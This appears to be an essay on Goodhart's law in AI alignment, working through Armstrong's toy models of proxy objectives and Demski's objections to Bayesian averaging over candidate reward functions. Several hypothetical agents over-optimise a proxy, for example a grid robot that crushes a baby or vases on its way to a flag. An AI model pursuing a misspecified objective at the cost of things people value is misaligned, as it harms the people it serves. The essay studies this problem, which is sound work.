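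In the nail factory, the near-best policy might be to make slightly fewer slivers, and its error would obviously be almost the same. Or it might be to cut up the world's railings into short rods, which also count as straight pieces of metal. To see that this has the same fault as making slivers, the agent needs to know that people want nails to hold things together.

The agent can prefer the default without being sure that the errors match. Let q be the probability that the near-best policy has the same error as the best-V policy, and suppose that otherwise its error is independent. The near-best policy is then worth 9 − 8q, so the agent prefers the default whenever q is above 1/8. Wrongly assuming independence loses the agent 7 on average (it gets 1 instead of 8), while wrongly assuming a shared error loses it only 1 (it gets 8 instead of 9).

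Extra power does not necessarily make this easier, even though it makes Armstrong's inequality stricter. If the two high scores rise to 20 and 19 while the possible errors stay the same, only one pair of errors satisfies the inequality, namely 12 for the default and −12 for the best-V policy. The default is then worth 12 and the best-V policy 8. But the near-best policy is worth 19 if its error is independent, so the agent prefers the default only if q exceeds 7/12. If the possible errors doubled to −24, 0 or 24 as the scores rose, the threshold would be only 3/16. The agent therefore needs to know whether errors grow with V, which it can't learn from the inequality alone.

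The reader who raised the objection suggested a stronger assumption, that the default beats every policy that does "too well" on V. Applying this to both high-scoring policies in the original example, with independent errors, raises the default to 9.6 and lowers the best-V and near-best policies to 2.8 and 1.8. The agent then stays with the default without knowing that any errors match. The reader wasn't sure this was much of an advance, because it might only be a complicated way to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts a good enough score instead of looking for the highest. Somebody also has to decide what counts as "too well", which takes some knowledge of where V stops tracking U.

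### One unknown behind many errors

The agent needs less help if a single unknown quantity determines the errors of many policies. Another reader's example in the same comments is a good test of this, though the reader offered it to show that knowing about Goodhart's law cannot by itself prevent Goodhart failures. People care about U = x + 2y, but they have only experienced y = 10 and x between 1 and 4, so they don't realise that y matters and adopt the proxy V = x. Currently x is 2 and U is 22. Both features use the same resources, so x + y can't exceed 20. The agent can raise x to 10 without reducing y, which increases U to 30. Raising x further takes resources from y, and by x = 20, y is 0 and U has fallen to 20.

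The reader argued that the agent could know that U is a weighted sum, that V omits exactly one feature and that the resource limit is linear, and still not know when to stop. If the resources are already fully used, the agent shouldn't start, because it would give up something more valuable. If resources are unlimited, or the missing feature is worth less than x, it should never stop.

Armstrong's fact separates these cases, because the default beats the V-maximising policy only in the first. Suppose the agent knows the resource limit and that U = x + ky, but not k. If its belief about k is symmetric around zero, the average error is zero and it chooses x = 20. If it then learns that the current state, with x = 2 and y = 10, is better than that, it can infer that 2 + 10k > 20, so k must be above 1.8. A unit of y is therefore worth more than a unit of x, so the agent puts all the resources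 into y, and U reaches its maximum of 40.

The agent never finds out that k is 2, and would choose the same policy if it thought k was 50. In the three-policy example, the same fact ruled out only one policy. Here it settles the choice, because every policy's error is the same unknown k multiplied by an amount of y that the agent can work out. Knowing this is far less than knowing U, but the designers still had to suspect that y might matter. That had not occurred to the people in the reader's example, who had never seen y change.

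## Encoding which things might matter and how badly their loss hurts

Designers who suspect their proxy leaves something out can tell the agent so, even if they can't say what is missing. Armstrong built several small models to show what an agent can do with such vague information. In each, the designers give the agent a fact about which things might matter, or about how much people lose when one of those things disappears.

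### A thousand candidates

The world in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* has 1,005 variables, which all start at zero and can only go up. The agent knows that people care about 5 of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and spending x on a variable raises it to √x, so each additional unit spent on a variable raises it by less than the one before.

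An agent whose proxy is the average of the five known variables spends 200 on each, which raises each to about 14.1 and leaves everything else at zero. If U is the average of the 105 variables people care about, the agent achieves only 5 × 14.1 / 105, or about 0.67.

Now suppose the designers tell the agent that 100 of the other 1,000 variables matter. Each of these variables has a one in ten chance of mattering, so the agent gives it a tenth of the weight of a known variable. The agent does best when the last bit of budget adds the same amount wherever it goes, and with square-root returns this means setting each variable in proportion to its weight. If the known variables are at k and the others at k/10, the agent uses 5k² + 1,000(k/10)² = 15k² of its budget. Setting this equal to the full budget of 1,000 gives k ≈ 8.2. The expected average rises to about 1.17.

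The designers may also know that people's values are fragile, meaning that losing any one of several important features ruins most of the value of an outcome. (*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) uses the term for a different claim, that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation.) Armstrong encodes fragility in the simplest way, by making U the lowest value among the 105 variables that people care about. Any of the 1,005 variables might then determine U, so the agent raises them all to the same level, just under 1.

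| What the agent maximises | Known five | Each of the other 1,000 | Average of the 105 | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the known five | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The number of variables that matter accounts for most of the effect here. The agent in the second row has no information about fragility, yet even its worst variable is 0.82.

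Designers can get this number somewhat wrong, but underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. If they think 500 of the 1,000 variables matter, the agent still achieves an average of 1.04. If they think only 10 matter, it achieves 0.80, which is not much better than ignoring all 1,000. The agent that maximises the minimum doesn't need the number, as long as every variable costs the same.

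### When some variables cost more

Fragility matters more when some variables need more investment than others. Armstrong makes between 1 and 99 of the uncertain variables "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same value. He stops at 99 so that at least one of the 100 variables people care about isn't stiff.

The agent that maximises the expected average almost gives up on the stiff variables. When there are 99 of them, it raises each to only 0.02, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary uncertain variables. About ten of the 99 probably matter, but neglecting them reduces the expected average only from 1.17 to 1.13. (Armstrong's graph shows a fall from about 0.13 to 0.12, which is roughly what one gets by dividing the total by all 1,005 variables instead of by 105.)

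For the agent that maximises the expected minimum, let a be the value of the ordinary variables, b the value of the stiff ones, and p the probability that none of the stiff ones matters. The expected minimum is pa + (1 − p)b. With n stiff variables that each cost c times as much, the agent keeps b below a only if

p / (1,005 − n) > (1 − p) / (cn).

Each side is the gain from raising one group slightly, divided by the cost of doing so when both groups start at the same level. With one stiff variable and c = 40, the left side is about 0.0009 and the right side 0.0025. The agent therefore raises the stiff variable as high as the rest, because raising it has a lower cost than raising 1,004 ordinary ones. The same holds for any number of stiff variables up to 99.

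Armstrong describes a different pattern, in which the agent neglects the stiff variables while there are few of them and treats all variables alike once there are about 40. The inequality gives this pattern if a stiff variable's value is the square root of the investment, divided by 40, so that the same value requires 1,600 times as much investment.

| Stiff variables | Chance that none matters | Value of ordinary variables | Value of stiff variables | Expected minimum |
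|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 1.4% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 99 | 0.002% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With one stiff variable, the agent gambles that people don't care about it. The more stiff variables there are, the more likely this gamble is to fail, and from 39 onwards the agent stops taking it. Armstrong writes that this cautious behaviour "does not feel Goodharty at all". But with 40 stiff variables, the agent spends over 98 per cent of its budget on them, although only about four matter.

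Whether the expense is justified depends on whether values are fragile. The next table returns to Armstrong's stated cost, 40 times the ordinary one, with 99 stiff variables, and compares what an agent achieves when its belief about the shape of U is right and when it is wrong.

| What the agent believes about U | Result if U is the average | Result if U is the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| U is the average | 1.13 | 0.02 |
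| U is the minimum | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Even odds on each | 1.03 | 0.22 |

An agent that wrongly believes values are fragile gets 40 per cent of the attainable value, while one that wrongly believes they simply add up gets 5 per cent. The last row supports the sufficiency claim, since an agent that doesn't know which belief is right keeps 92 per cent in one case and about half in the other. Armstrong similarly suggests that a softened minimum, or a mixture, would also work and would allow less conservative trade-offs.

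In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he replaces the single minimum with three categories of variable. Some variables contribute to value roughly in proportion to their amount. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, may be necessary for the rest to have any value. Variables in the third category, such as suffering, may cause a disaster if they go too far below zero. The agent knows how many variables in each category really belong there, but not which ones.

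Armstrong argues that errors in these numbers tend to do little harm because they only rescale parts of the objective. But putting a variable in the wrong category can be as bad as leaving it out. For example, if the agent treats conscious minds as one more good to add up, it may trade them away for a larger amount of something else.

An agent given the right category and the right number will still gamble. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are truly necessary. Letting one of the 100 fail then has a one in ten chance of destroying everything, so the agent accepts the risk whenever the rest of the world improves by more than 11 per cent. A powerful agent might find many such trades. To prevent them, we must also encode that the gain from doubling an already good world is smaller than the loss from losing it.

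### Interactions, changing relationships and computation

Readers of the 2018 essay asked about several features of the world that its 1,005-variable model leaves out. One pointed out that variables interact, since a civilisation that wants both energy and a clean environment may strip-mine a forest to get the energy. Armstrong answered that the budget captures some of this, because spending on one variable leaves less for the others, and that designers could model more complicated trade-offs in a similar way. Modelling this one requires knowing that mining destroys forests, but a capable agent could learn that fact about the world without being told anything about what people value.

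Another reader thought the approach left out extremal and causal Goodhart failures that involve variables people certainly care about. Armstrong replied that if designers expect the relationship between such a variable and the goal to change, and include this in the utility, the agent will optimise more conservatively. The designers don't have to know where the relationship breaks down, but they need a probability distribution over that point, which lies in a range nobody has observed. Armstrong conceded that the model does not handle adversaries or values that change over time.

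A third reader suspected that there are too many variables for any agent to take them all into account. There are more than 10^139 ways to choose 100 variables out of 1,000. The agent in the model doesn't have to check each combination, because all the ordinary uncertain variables are interchangeable and so are all the stiff ones. If the variables differed, an agent maximising the average could still do the calculation, since it needs only the probability that each variable matters. An agent maximising the minimum would also need to know how likely the variables are to matter together, which could make the calculation unmanageable. The objection is therefore most serious for fragile values, where the error model helps most.

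Armstrong also pointed out that the agent receives a complete list of the 1,000 candidates, while real designers might not have such a list. He suggested that some process might find new variables by studying human minds, but admitted that this could be difficult.

The variables in the model can also only go up, and people always prefer them higher. Suppose the agent suspects that people care about a variable but thinks they are equally likely to want it high or low. If U is a sum, this doubt doesn't affect the agent's choices, and it may push the variable anywhere as a side effect. The designers could prevent this by telling the agent that people would lose a great deal if the variable moved far in either direction.

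### Objects of unknown value

In another of Armstrong's models, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses one point for every turn it spends elsewhere. With no other penalty, it runs over a baby in its way. When the designers add a penalty of 100 for that, the robot avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which people also value. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. An agent banned from one harmful action takes a similar action that the ban doesn't cover.

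Adding a ban on crushing vases wouldn't be enough for the next grid, which contains six types of object whose value the robot doesn't know. So the designers tell the robot that people typically care about one object in six, and that crushing such an object loses it 10 points. They get these figures by generalising from examples that people have labelled. The robot's best route then takes nine turns and crushes two objects, for an expected reward of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

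The designers' fact determines the expected loss from crushing an unknown object. At one in six, the expected loss is about 1.7 points, so the robot will take one extra turn to avoid an object but not two. At one in three, it will take up to three extra turns, and in Armstrong's grid it then picks a route that risks only one object. At one in twelve, it won't take any. The estimate can be rough as long as the error doesn't change how many extra turns the robot will take.

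This agent needs less information than the one that maximises the minimum. Because the penalties are added together, the expected reward is the same whether the two objects' values are independent or always go together. But the chance that both objects matter and the reward is −29 is 1 in 36 if the values are independent and 1 in 6 if they always go together. An agent would have to account for this difference if losing both objects were more than twice as bad as losing one.

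The robot is uncertain about which objects matter, but its designers have already divided the world into objects, chosen crushing as the harm to avoid, and decided how to weigh damage against time. The robot would incur no penalty for moving a vase out of its owner's reach, because only crushing counts as damage.

### Left or right

An agent can be right to ignore the less likely possibility, like the slot-machine player who never sees the results. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong puts a robot in the middle of a row of three squares. Each turn, it can move one square or stay put. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for each turn the robot spends on the left square, and the other does the same for the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1 per cent to the left function and 49.9 per cent to the right, and it can never learn more.

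The best policy is to go left and stay there forever, which earns an expected 0.501 a turn. A difference of 0.2 percentage points makes the right-hand reward irrelevant, which looks like a Goodhart failure. But even someone who cares only about the right square would get no more on average from a robot that splits its time between the two sides, if they had to choose its policy before knowing which function would be more probable. If either function is equally likely to come out ahead, always following the more probable one gives this person an even chance of a reward on every turn, or 0.5 a turn on average. A robot that keeps moving back and forth spends half its time in the middle and reaches the right square only one turn in four. Longer stays on each side bring the average closer to 0.5 but never above it.

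So both sides would agree to the policy in advance, and one would regret it afterwards. Armstrong concludes that people object to this kind of behaviour because they know something about their values that the robot doesn't. Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, added that the argument depends on the robot being unable to learn. If it could gather evidence about the true reward, settling on the most probable function or on the average would almost always be worse than doing so.

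### How quickly more of the same loses value

People may know, for example, that their values have diminishing returns. As Armstrong puts it, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't equivalent to an ideal one. He changes the robot's rewards so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there gives a reward of 1/(1 + ln n), and has the robot discount later rewards slightly. The robot then returns to both squares infinitely often, whatever nonzero probabilities it starts with.

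A robot that goes right infinitely often can still take a very long time to do so first. If it thinks the left function is r times as probable as the right one, it first goes right after about e^(r − 1) turns, ignoring the discount and the turn lost in the middle. That is about 3 turns when r is 2, about 8,100 when r is 10, and more than 10^42 when r is 99.

The designers need to know roughly how fast returns diminish, not just that they do, because the rate strongly affects how the robot divides its time. If the total reward from a square grew as the square root of the time spent there, as in the model with 1,005 variables, the robot would divide its time in proportion to the squares of the probabilities. With r at 99, it would spend about one turn in 9,800 on the right.

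One commenter expected this rate to be hard to infer and thought a wrong rate would cause milder versions of the same failures. The commenter also thought averaging over several possible rates would be a problem, because the functions whose returns diminish most slowly would grow largest and dominate the average. In reply, Armstrong proposed rescaling the functions to prevent this.

### When one action can serve both objectives

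The robot may also be able to compromise. Armstrong adds two squares. The first gives a reward of 0.7 under the left function and 0.5 under the right one, and the second gives the reverse. With the original beliefs, the first square's expected reward is 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5, or about 0.60 a turn, so the robot prefers it to the left square. It goes back to preferring the left square only if its probability for the left function exceeds 62.5 per cent. The robot protects the less probable objective here even though the rewards have no diminishing returns.

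But an extra square can also make things worse. If it scores 1.5 under the left function and −0.1 under the right, it is worth about 0.70 a turn, and the robot will choose it. The result is then worse under the less probable objective than if the robot had done nothing.

Armstrong describes the difference using the Pareto boundary, the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. If the boundary bulges outwards, a compromise does fairly well on every objective and small errors in the agent's beliefs have small effects, but if it is flat, small errors can move the agent from one extreme to the other. A contributor to the *Alignment Newsletter* worried that limited resources would usually put objectives in conflict. Armstrong thought competition for resources was less of a problem than directly opposed objectives, such as making as many flourishing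 lives as possible and preventing suffering at any cost.

A comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* describes an agent that gives even odds to two goals, maximising paperclips and maximising staples. The agent might make an object that serves as both. Even if such an object counted fully as each, it would be worth making only if it used less than twice the material of a simple paperclip. Otherwise the agent fills the universe with either paperclips or staples, whichever take less material.

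Another commenter thought real candidates would overlap more than this, at least when the uncertainty is about what causes what. Suppose designers don't know whether to aim for endorphins, the brain chemicals associated with pleasure, or for a satisfying life. A satisfying life produces some endorphins, but drugging people doesn't give them a satisfying life. An agent that gives weight to both targets therefore has a reason to aim for the satisfying life. The commenter conceded that this fails if the endorphin target is wrong enough, because the agent can produce far more endorphins by other means.

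### Putting the candidates on one scale

Units matter when an agent averages reward functions, as they did for the mirror-image objective in the nail factory, because changing the units has the same effect on the agent's choice as changing its beliefs. If the right-hand function gave 100 points a turn, the robot would go right whenever it assigned that function a probability above 1 in 101.

An agent with many candidate functions will tend to find some much easier to satisfy than the rest. For example, it may be far easier to raise a variable that records whether people are flourishing than to make them flourish. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse, because the agent puts its effort into whichever functions are easy to satisfy and not too improbable. His remedy is normalisation, or rescaling every function before averaging. He says the standard methods introduce small distortions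 but remove this problem entirely.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* examines these methods for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Min-max normalisation gives the worst policy available to the agent a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. Mean-max normalisation sets the gap between the average policy and the best one to 1. No method was best in every respect.

Mean-max, for instance, is sensitive to duplicate options. Suppose a robot can stay on the left or the right square and gives the left function a probability of 60 per cent. Under either method it goes left. Adding a second right-hand square identical to the first changes nothing that anybody cares about, but it makes the average policy better according to the right function and worse according to the left one. Mean-max therefore multiplies the right function by 3 and the left one by only 1.5, and the robot goes right,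 since 0.4 × 3 is more than 0.6 × 1.5.

Min-max avoids this, but its scale depends on how bad the worst policy would be, even if the agent would never choose that policy. One commenter objected that min-max gives overwhelming weight to theories in which nothing very bad can happen.

Designers can normalise without knowing which function is correct, but they need to know what the agent could achieve under each one and to choose a method. When the candidates are close, as they are for this robot, that choice can determine what the agent does.

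### Four conditions

Armstrong ends the essay with four conditions under which people "shouldn't unduly fear Goodhart effects".

| Condition | What designers need to know |
|---|---|
| The agent averages over all candidate reward functions instead of maximising the most probable one | The candidates' probabilities |
| The ideal reward function is among the candidates, and the agent doesn't give it an unfairly low probability | Enough about U to include it and to notice when a learning method penalises it |
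| All candidates are on a common scale | What the agent can achieve under each candidate, and which method of normalisation to use |
| If the ideal function has diminishing returns, the learning process includes them explicitly | Which goods have diminishing returns and roughly how fast they set in |

The first condition is the easiest to meet. In the world with compromise squares, a robot that followed only the more probable function would stay on the left and earn an expected 0.501 a turn instead of 0.60. Meeting the third condition mostly requires knowing what the agent can do. The second and fourth require knowing what people value, so the relocation objection is strongest there. The newsletter contributor found diminishing returns especially hard to predict. Armstrong considers the second condition the hardest to ensure, and he treats an ideal function missing from the candidates as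 the extreme case of failing it.

The ideal function may get too little weight because learning methods often favour simple hypotheses, and what people want is probably more complicated than most proxies for it. Suppose a method halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, and the hypotheses are the earlier two, happiness alone and happiness plus beauty. If including beauty takes four extra bits, the odds that beauty matters are 1 to 16, above the threshold of one in nineteen, and the agent preserves a little beauty. With five extra bits, the odds fall to 1 to 32, below the threshold, and the agent drives beauty to zero.

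Armstrong writes that in such a case it would be foolish to just be Bayesian about the reward function. The designers should make the ideal function more probable or, as a second best, force the agent to treat the candidates more fairly. To make it more probable, they would have to recognise that its low probability came from its complexity and not from evidence against it.

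## The objection that the encoded belief is itself a proxy

Armstrong's second condition is that designers include the ideal function among the candidates and give it a fair probability. Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that even this may not protect the ideal function. He describes the essay as "something like a response" to Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), which concludes that if designers account for all their uncertainty well, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". Demski had once made a similar claim, that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart, and he withdraws it in the essay. He objects that nobody has made a clear case that maximising expected utility is safe, though he doesn't argue that it is wrong.

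### Averaging flawed objectives

Demski starts from the intuition that if maximising a roughly right function is dangerous, maximising a weighted average of such functions should be dangerous too, because the average is also roughly right.

The premise about averages is correct. In the happiness and beauty example, an agent with even odds on whether beauty matters behaves exactly like one certain that U = x + y/2. Neither of its hypotheses gives beauty half weight, so it maximises a function that is wrong under both. Demski accepts that the average may be closer to the truth than any single candidate, and so may withstand more optimisation. But he calls this a quantitative difference, and expects the average to fail about as badly as a single candidate under enough optimisation.

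Increasing the budget in the example puts this to the test. Suppose people do care about both features.

| Budget | Best possible U | U if the agent maximises happiness alone | U if the agent has even odds on beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 6.47 |
| 2,000 | 19.93 | 10.97 | 19.76 |
| 2,000,000 | 39.86 | 20.93 | 39.69 |

As the agent becomes more powerful, the proxy's loss keeps growing, but the average's loss stays at 0.17. This happens because each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the last, so an agent that gives beauty any weight will eventually raise it.

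With constant costs, Demski's intuition is right. Suppose x + y can't exceed the budget, and the agent thinks there is a one in three chance that beauty matters, in which case it counts twice as much as happiness. The agent gives beauty an expected weight of 2/3, compared with 1 for happiness, so it spends everything on happiness, just as the proxy maximiser does. If beauty does matter, both agents get half of the best possible U, at any budget.

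### Updating without calibration

Updating on evidence doesn't always correct a wrong prior. Suppose a forecaster considers only two hypotheses, that it rains on 30 per cent of days or on 60 per cent, when it actually rains on 50 per cent. Bayesian updating drives the forecaster towards 60 per cent, and the forecasts stay ten points too high for ever, even though anyone who looked at the record could correct them.

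The forecaster's beliefs may never settle. If it rains on about 44.7 per cent of days, the evidence favours neither hypothesis on average, and the odds wander back and forth without limit. An agent's own actions can also keep its beliefs from settling. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) credits Nyarko with first identifying this in 1991, in the case of a monopolist with the wrong model of demand, whose beliefs can cycle for ever.

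Demski therefore thinks that calibrated learning, which corrects estimates based on their past errors, deals with regressional Goodhart better than Bayesian learning does. Suppose an agent finds that plans it values above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower its estimates for all such plans, and might then prefer plans valued at 0.989. This correction concerns the agent's own final scores, which makes it hard to express as a hypothesis about the world, so a Bayesian agent may have no hypothesis that leads to it.

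One reader asked why overestimates matter if the highest-scoring action is still the best one. Demski agreed that a correction that preserves the order of the final scores doesn't change which action the agent picks, but pointed out that agents also use estimates in earlier decisions. Suppose an agent has a safe option worth 0.6 and can give up 0.3 to keep access to a plan that it values at 0.99. It gives up the 0.3 because it expects to end up with 0.69, which is 0.09 more than the safe option. If the plan is really worth 0.5, the agent would have done better to keep the 0.3 and take the safe option.

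But calibration needs a record, and an agent has little or no record for extreme plans. Demski says this is why calibrated learning leaves extremal Goodhart unsolved.

### "As best we could"

Defenders of the sufficiency claim can answer that once designers have quantified their uncertainty as best they can, no rule does better than maximising expected value. Demski accepts this if the world really draws the true utility function from the given distribution, or if the distribution captures the designers' exact subjective uncertainty. In practice neither condition will hold, so the designers have to hope that the agent's prior is "good enough".

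The *AISC team report* guesses that the ideal belief must contain everything the designers know about where the proxy might stop tracking U, and gives moral rules such as "don't kill people" as an extreme example. On this view, a rule that looks like a constraint on the agent is evidence about W that the designers failed to put into the distribution.

The same dispute arose among people who choose charities. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that Bayesian corrections to charity estimates usually need a prior that nobody has. A "wrong-way reduction", a term from the writer David Chapman, is a simple solution that turns out to be more troublesome than the original problem. The analyst accepts that the correction may work very well for an organisation that has many past estimates and precisely measured results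 to compare them with. But most charitable programmes have no such record.

A common way to fill the gap is to treat every possibility as equally probable. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* objects that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". In the happiness and beauty example, designers who know nothing might list two possibilities, that beauty matters or that it doesn't, and give each a probability of 1/2. If they instead asked separately about natural and artistic beauty, they would have four possibilities. Some kind of beauty would matter in three of them, so the probability that beauty matters would be 3/4.

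A critic in the forum discussion of the essay replied that it is also very hard to argue against any particular prior, and asked how anyone could adjust for the optimizer's curse without using probability. This fairly defends using a rough prior when there is nothing better, but it doesn't restore the theorem's guarantee.

Armstrong had a different answer to the worry that the world is too complicated for any explicit distribution. In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he suggested that designers only need to define something that will recognise a problem when it comes up, rather than foresee every problem themselves. They would then have less to anticipate, but the definition would still have to work in situations that nobody has seen.

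### A broad prior

Designers who can't write the ideal belief might aim for a broad one. The argument is that a distribution can do harm only by giving too little weight to the truth, so one that gives reasonable weight to everything plausible should be safe.

An agent's prior over the value of its actions can be too wide. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a post on a personal blog, argues that people's priors will usually be wider than the true distribution, and that some of the optimizer's curse then survives the Bayesian correction. In the earlier case of a hundred actions, the top-scoring action had an average score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. An agent whose prior has variance 4, instead of the correct 1, multiplies the score by 4/5 and expects a value of 2.84. The wider the prior, the closer the agent's estimate is to the uncorrected score.

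Demski's own objection concerns the weights of the candidate objectives. A weight sets the rate at which the agent trades one objective against another, but doesn't reserve a share of resources. Suppose the agent gives U a weight of 0.4 and each of two wrong objectives a weight of 0.3. Each objective ranges from 0 for its worst available action to 1 for its best.

| Action | U | First wrong objective | Second wrong objective | Weighted average |
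|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The agent picks B, which scores zero on U, although U is the most probable of the three candidate objectives. Action A was a decent compromise, but its scores on the two wrong objectives are too low to outweigh B's.

A weight above one half rules this out. Let w be the weight on U.

1. The best action by U gives U a value of 1 and the other objectives at least 0, so its average is at least w.
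2. An action that gives U a value of 0 gives the others at most 1, so its average is at most 1 − w.
3. If w is above 1/2, then w is greater than 1 − w, so the agent never picks an action that gives U a value of 0.

The guarantee is weak when w is just above 1/2. By the same reasoning, the chosen action gives U a value of at least 2 − 1/w, which is 0.04 at w = 0.51, 0.33 at w = 0.6 and 0.89 at w = 0.9. Below 1/2, the outcome depends on the available actions. With all three available and the remaining weight split evenly, the agent prefers A to B once w is above about 0.46. If A weren't available, it would choose B at any w below 1/2.

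Designers who can give U more than half the weight are more confident in it than in all the alternatives together, and they would hardly need an error model. A broad prior gives each objective little weight. If the agent weights a thousand objectives equally, it will reduce one of them from 1 to 0 whenever the others gain more than about 0.001 each on average. The sacrificed objective may well not be U, but Demski says nobody can call it unlikely to be U without assuming something about what highly optimised outcomes are like.

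### Steep losses

Armstrong replied in the same comments that the one-half threshold applies only if U is roughly linear in resources. If values are fragile, an action that destroys a key feature sharply lowers U, so the agent has a reason to avoid it even when U has a modest weight.

In the example, suppose B gives U a value of −1 instead of 0. Its average falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the agent picks A. The designers don't need to know the size of the loss, because the agent picks A for any value below −0.2.

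But the reply changes U's scale as well as its shape. If the agent rescales U to run from 0 to 1 again, A is worth 0.85 by U and B is worth 0. The averages are then 0.58 for A and 0.60 for B, so the agent goes back to B. After rescaling, the agent picks A only if B's original value by U is below −2. If that value is −9, for example, A is worth 0.97 on the new scale and its average is 0.63. A steep enough loss therefore protects U even after rescaling, because it puts every tolerable compromise close to the best action on U's new scale.

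This protection depends on a fact about U that was not in the original weights. Armstrong called it "the kind of information that you need to include" to have any chance of defeating Goodhart. He was referring to the softened minimum from his earlier model, taken over all the candidate features with different weights. Demski agreed that the argument needed more assumptions, but wasn't sure he wanted them to be about resources. Armstrong concluded that extra information of this kind can reduce Goodhart failures, but that it isn't clear whether it can remove them completely.

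### Candidates that fit the same evidence

Demski preferred to look for an assumption about how the agent learns its candidates. If the candidates all fit the same evidence about what people want, they should agree about a lot, which makes it hard to score well on some while failing completely on others. He thought this was promising but not quite enough.

Without shared evidence, an agent that considers paperclips and staples equally likely to be its goal usually pursues just one of them. The commenter who gave the endorphin example argued that the correct causal account is more likely than most to improve every measure. The commenter suggested testing this on random causal diagrams in which a system controls some of the variables, but had not done so.

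Candidates that fit the same evidence can still differ on plans unlike anything in it. Suppose ten equally probable candidates assign 0.8 to the best familiar plan. Nine assign 1 to a strange plan, and the tenth assigns it 0. The strange plan averages 0.9, so the agent chooses it. In Demski's words, the candidates that give such plans low values "just happen to be out-voted". If the tenth candidate is U, people lose everything, and none of the agent's evidence could have shown this in advance.

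One reader thought the agent would ask first. In this example, a reliable answer about the tenth candidate would let the agent choose the strange plan nine times in ten and the familiar one otherwise, for an average of 0.98. Asking could therefore raise the average by up to 0.08. Demski replied that the agent won't use unlimited resources to settle every doubt, and that it may eventually be left with candidates it can't tell apart using its evidence. It will then optimise their average.

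The same reader argued that U needn't be among the candidates, provided that every plan that scores badly under U also scores badly under at least one candidate. Demski thought it might be possible to make this precise. In an average, though, high scores under the other candidates can outweigh that low score, as the tenth candidate shows.

Demski mentions one rule under which it would be a veto. The agent could multiply the candidates' values, each raised to the power of its weight, instead of adding them. In the table of three actions, A then scores 0.50 and B and C score 0, so the agent chooses A. Demski expects the rule to have problems. One is that a wrong objective with a weight of one in a million would have the same veto, which could rule out every useful action.

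### A proxy for the ideal belief

We can make Demski's intuition about averages more exact by comparing the agent's belief with the ideal belief instead of with U. As before, let f be the estimate of an action's value under the ideal belief and g the estimate under the encoded belief. Designers want the agent to maximise f, but nobody can compute f, so the agent maximises g. The *AISC team report* points out that g is now a proxy for f, as V was for U, and calls the result a second-level Goodhart's law.

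The camp's team illustrated this with a simulation of safe actions, whose proxy scores are accurate, and unsafe actions, whose scores are nearly useless. An agent with the ideal belief can tell the two apart and avoid the unsafe ones. When the agent has only an estimated belief, the unsafe actions bring back the Goodhart effect. The team built this outcome into the example, so the simulation shows how the failure could return but not how often it would.

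The agent could also have a distribution over how its belief might be wrong. But someone has to encode that distribution too, and it may differ from the ideal one, which gives a third level. The team's intuition is that further levels don't help. The encoded belief was already the agent's best attempt to use what it knows, so if another level improved it, the agent must have done the first calculation badly.

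There is also a mathematical reason why another level adds little. Suppose the agent can't decide whether beauty's probability should be 1/10 or 1/2, and gives even odds to each. Its expected utility is then the same as that of an agent with a probability of 3/10, so it makes the same choice. A second level can help when the agent has evidence about it, as in Smith and Winkler's hierarchical method, which gets that evidence from the scores.

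Some decision theorists stop the regress by changing the decision rule instead of adding another layer of averaging. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) calls it "often questionable" to presume that the correct model is among those a decision maker considers, and proposes a conservative rule that also accounts for models outside that set. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) combines a belief about models with two parameters, one for the decision maker's attitude to ambiguity and one for their attitude to misspecification. Someone still has to choose these parameters, but choosing a number is easier than specifying another distribution.

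### How much a wrong belief can cost

An endless series of levels would be fatal if every gap between the encoded and ideal beliefs led to disaster. It doesn't, because a small enough gap does little harm. Suppose f and g differ by at most e for every available action. Wentworth's argument about a proxy that is close to the goal everywhere then applies one level up. If b is the best action under the ideal belief and c is the one the agent chooses, then

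f(b) ≤ g(b) + e ≤ g(c) + e ≤ f(c) + 2e.

The middle step holds because the agent chose the action with the highest g. The other two hold because the estimates differ by at most e. The agent therefore loses at most 2e by using the wrong belief. This loss is measured in expected value under the ideal belief, so the actual outcome can still be bad.

The loss is often much smaller than 2e. Suppose the ideal belief gives beauty a probability of 1/2, and the designers encode 4/10. Beauty can't exceed 4.25 at the original budget, so f and g differ by at most 0.42. The bound is therefore 0.85, but the actual loss is about 0.01. If the designers encode 1/10 instead, the bound is 3.4 and the loss is 0.49.

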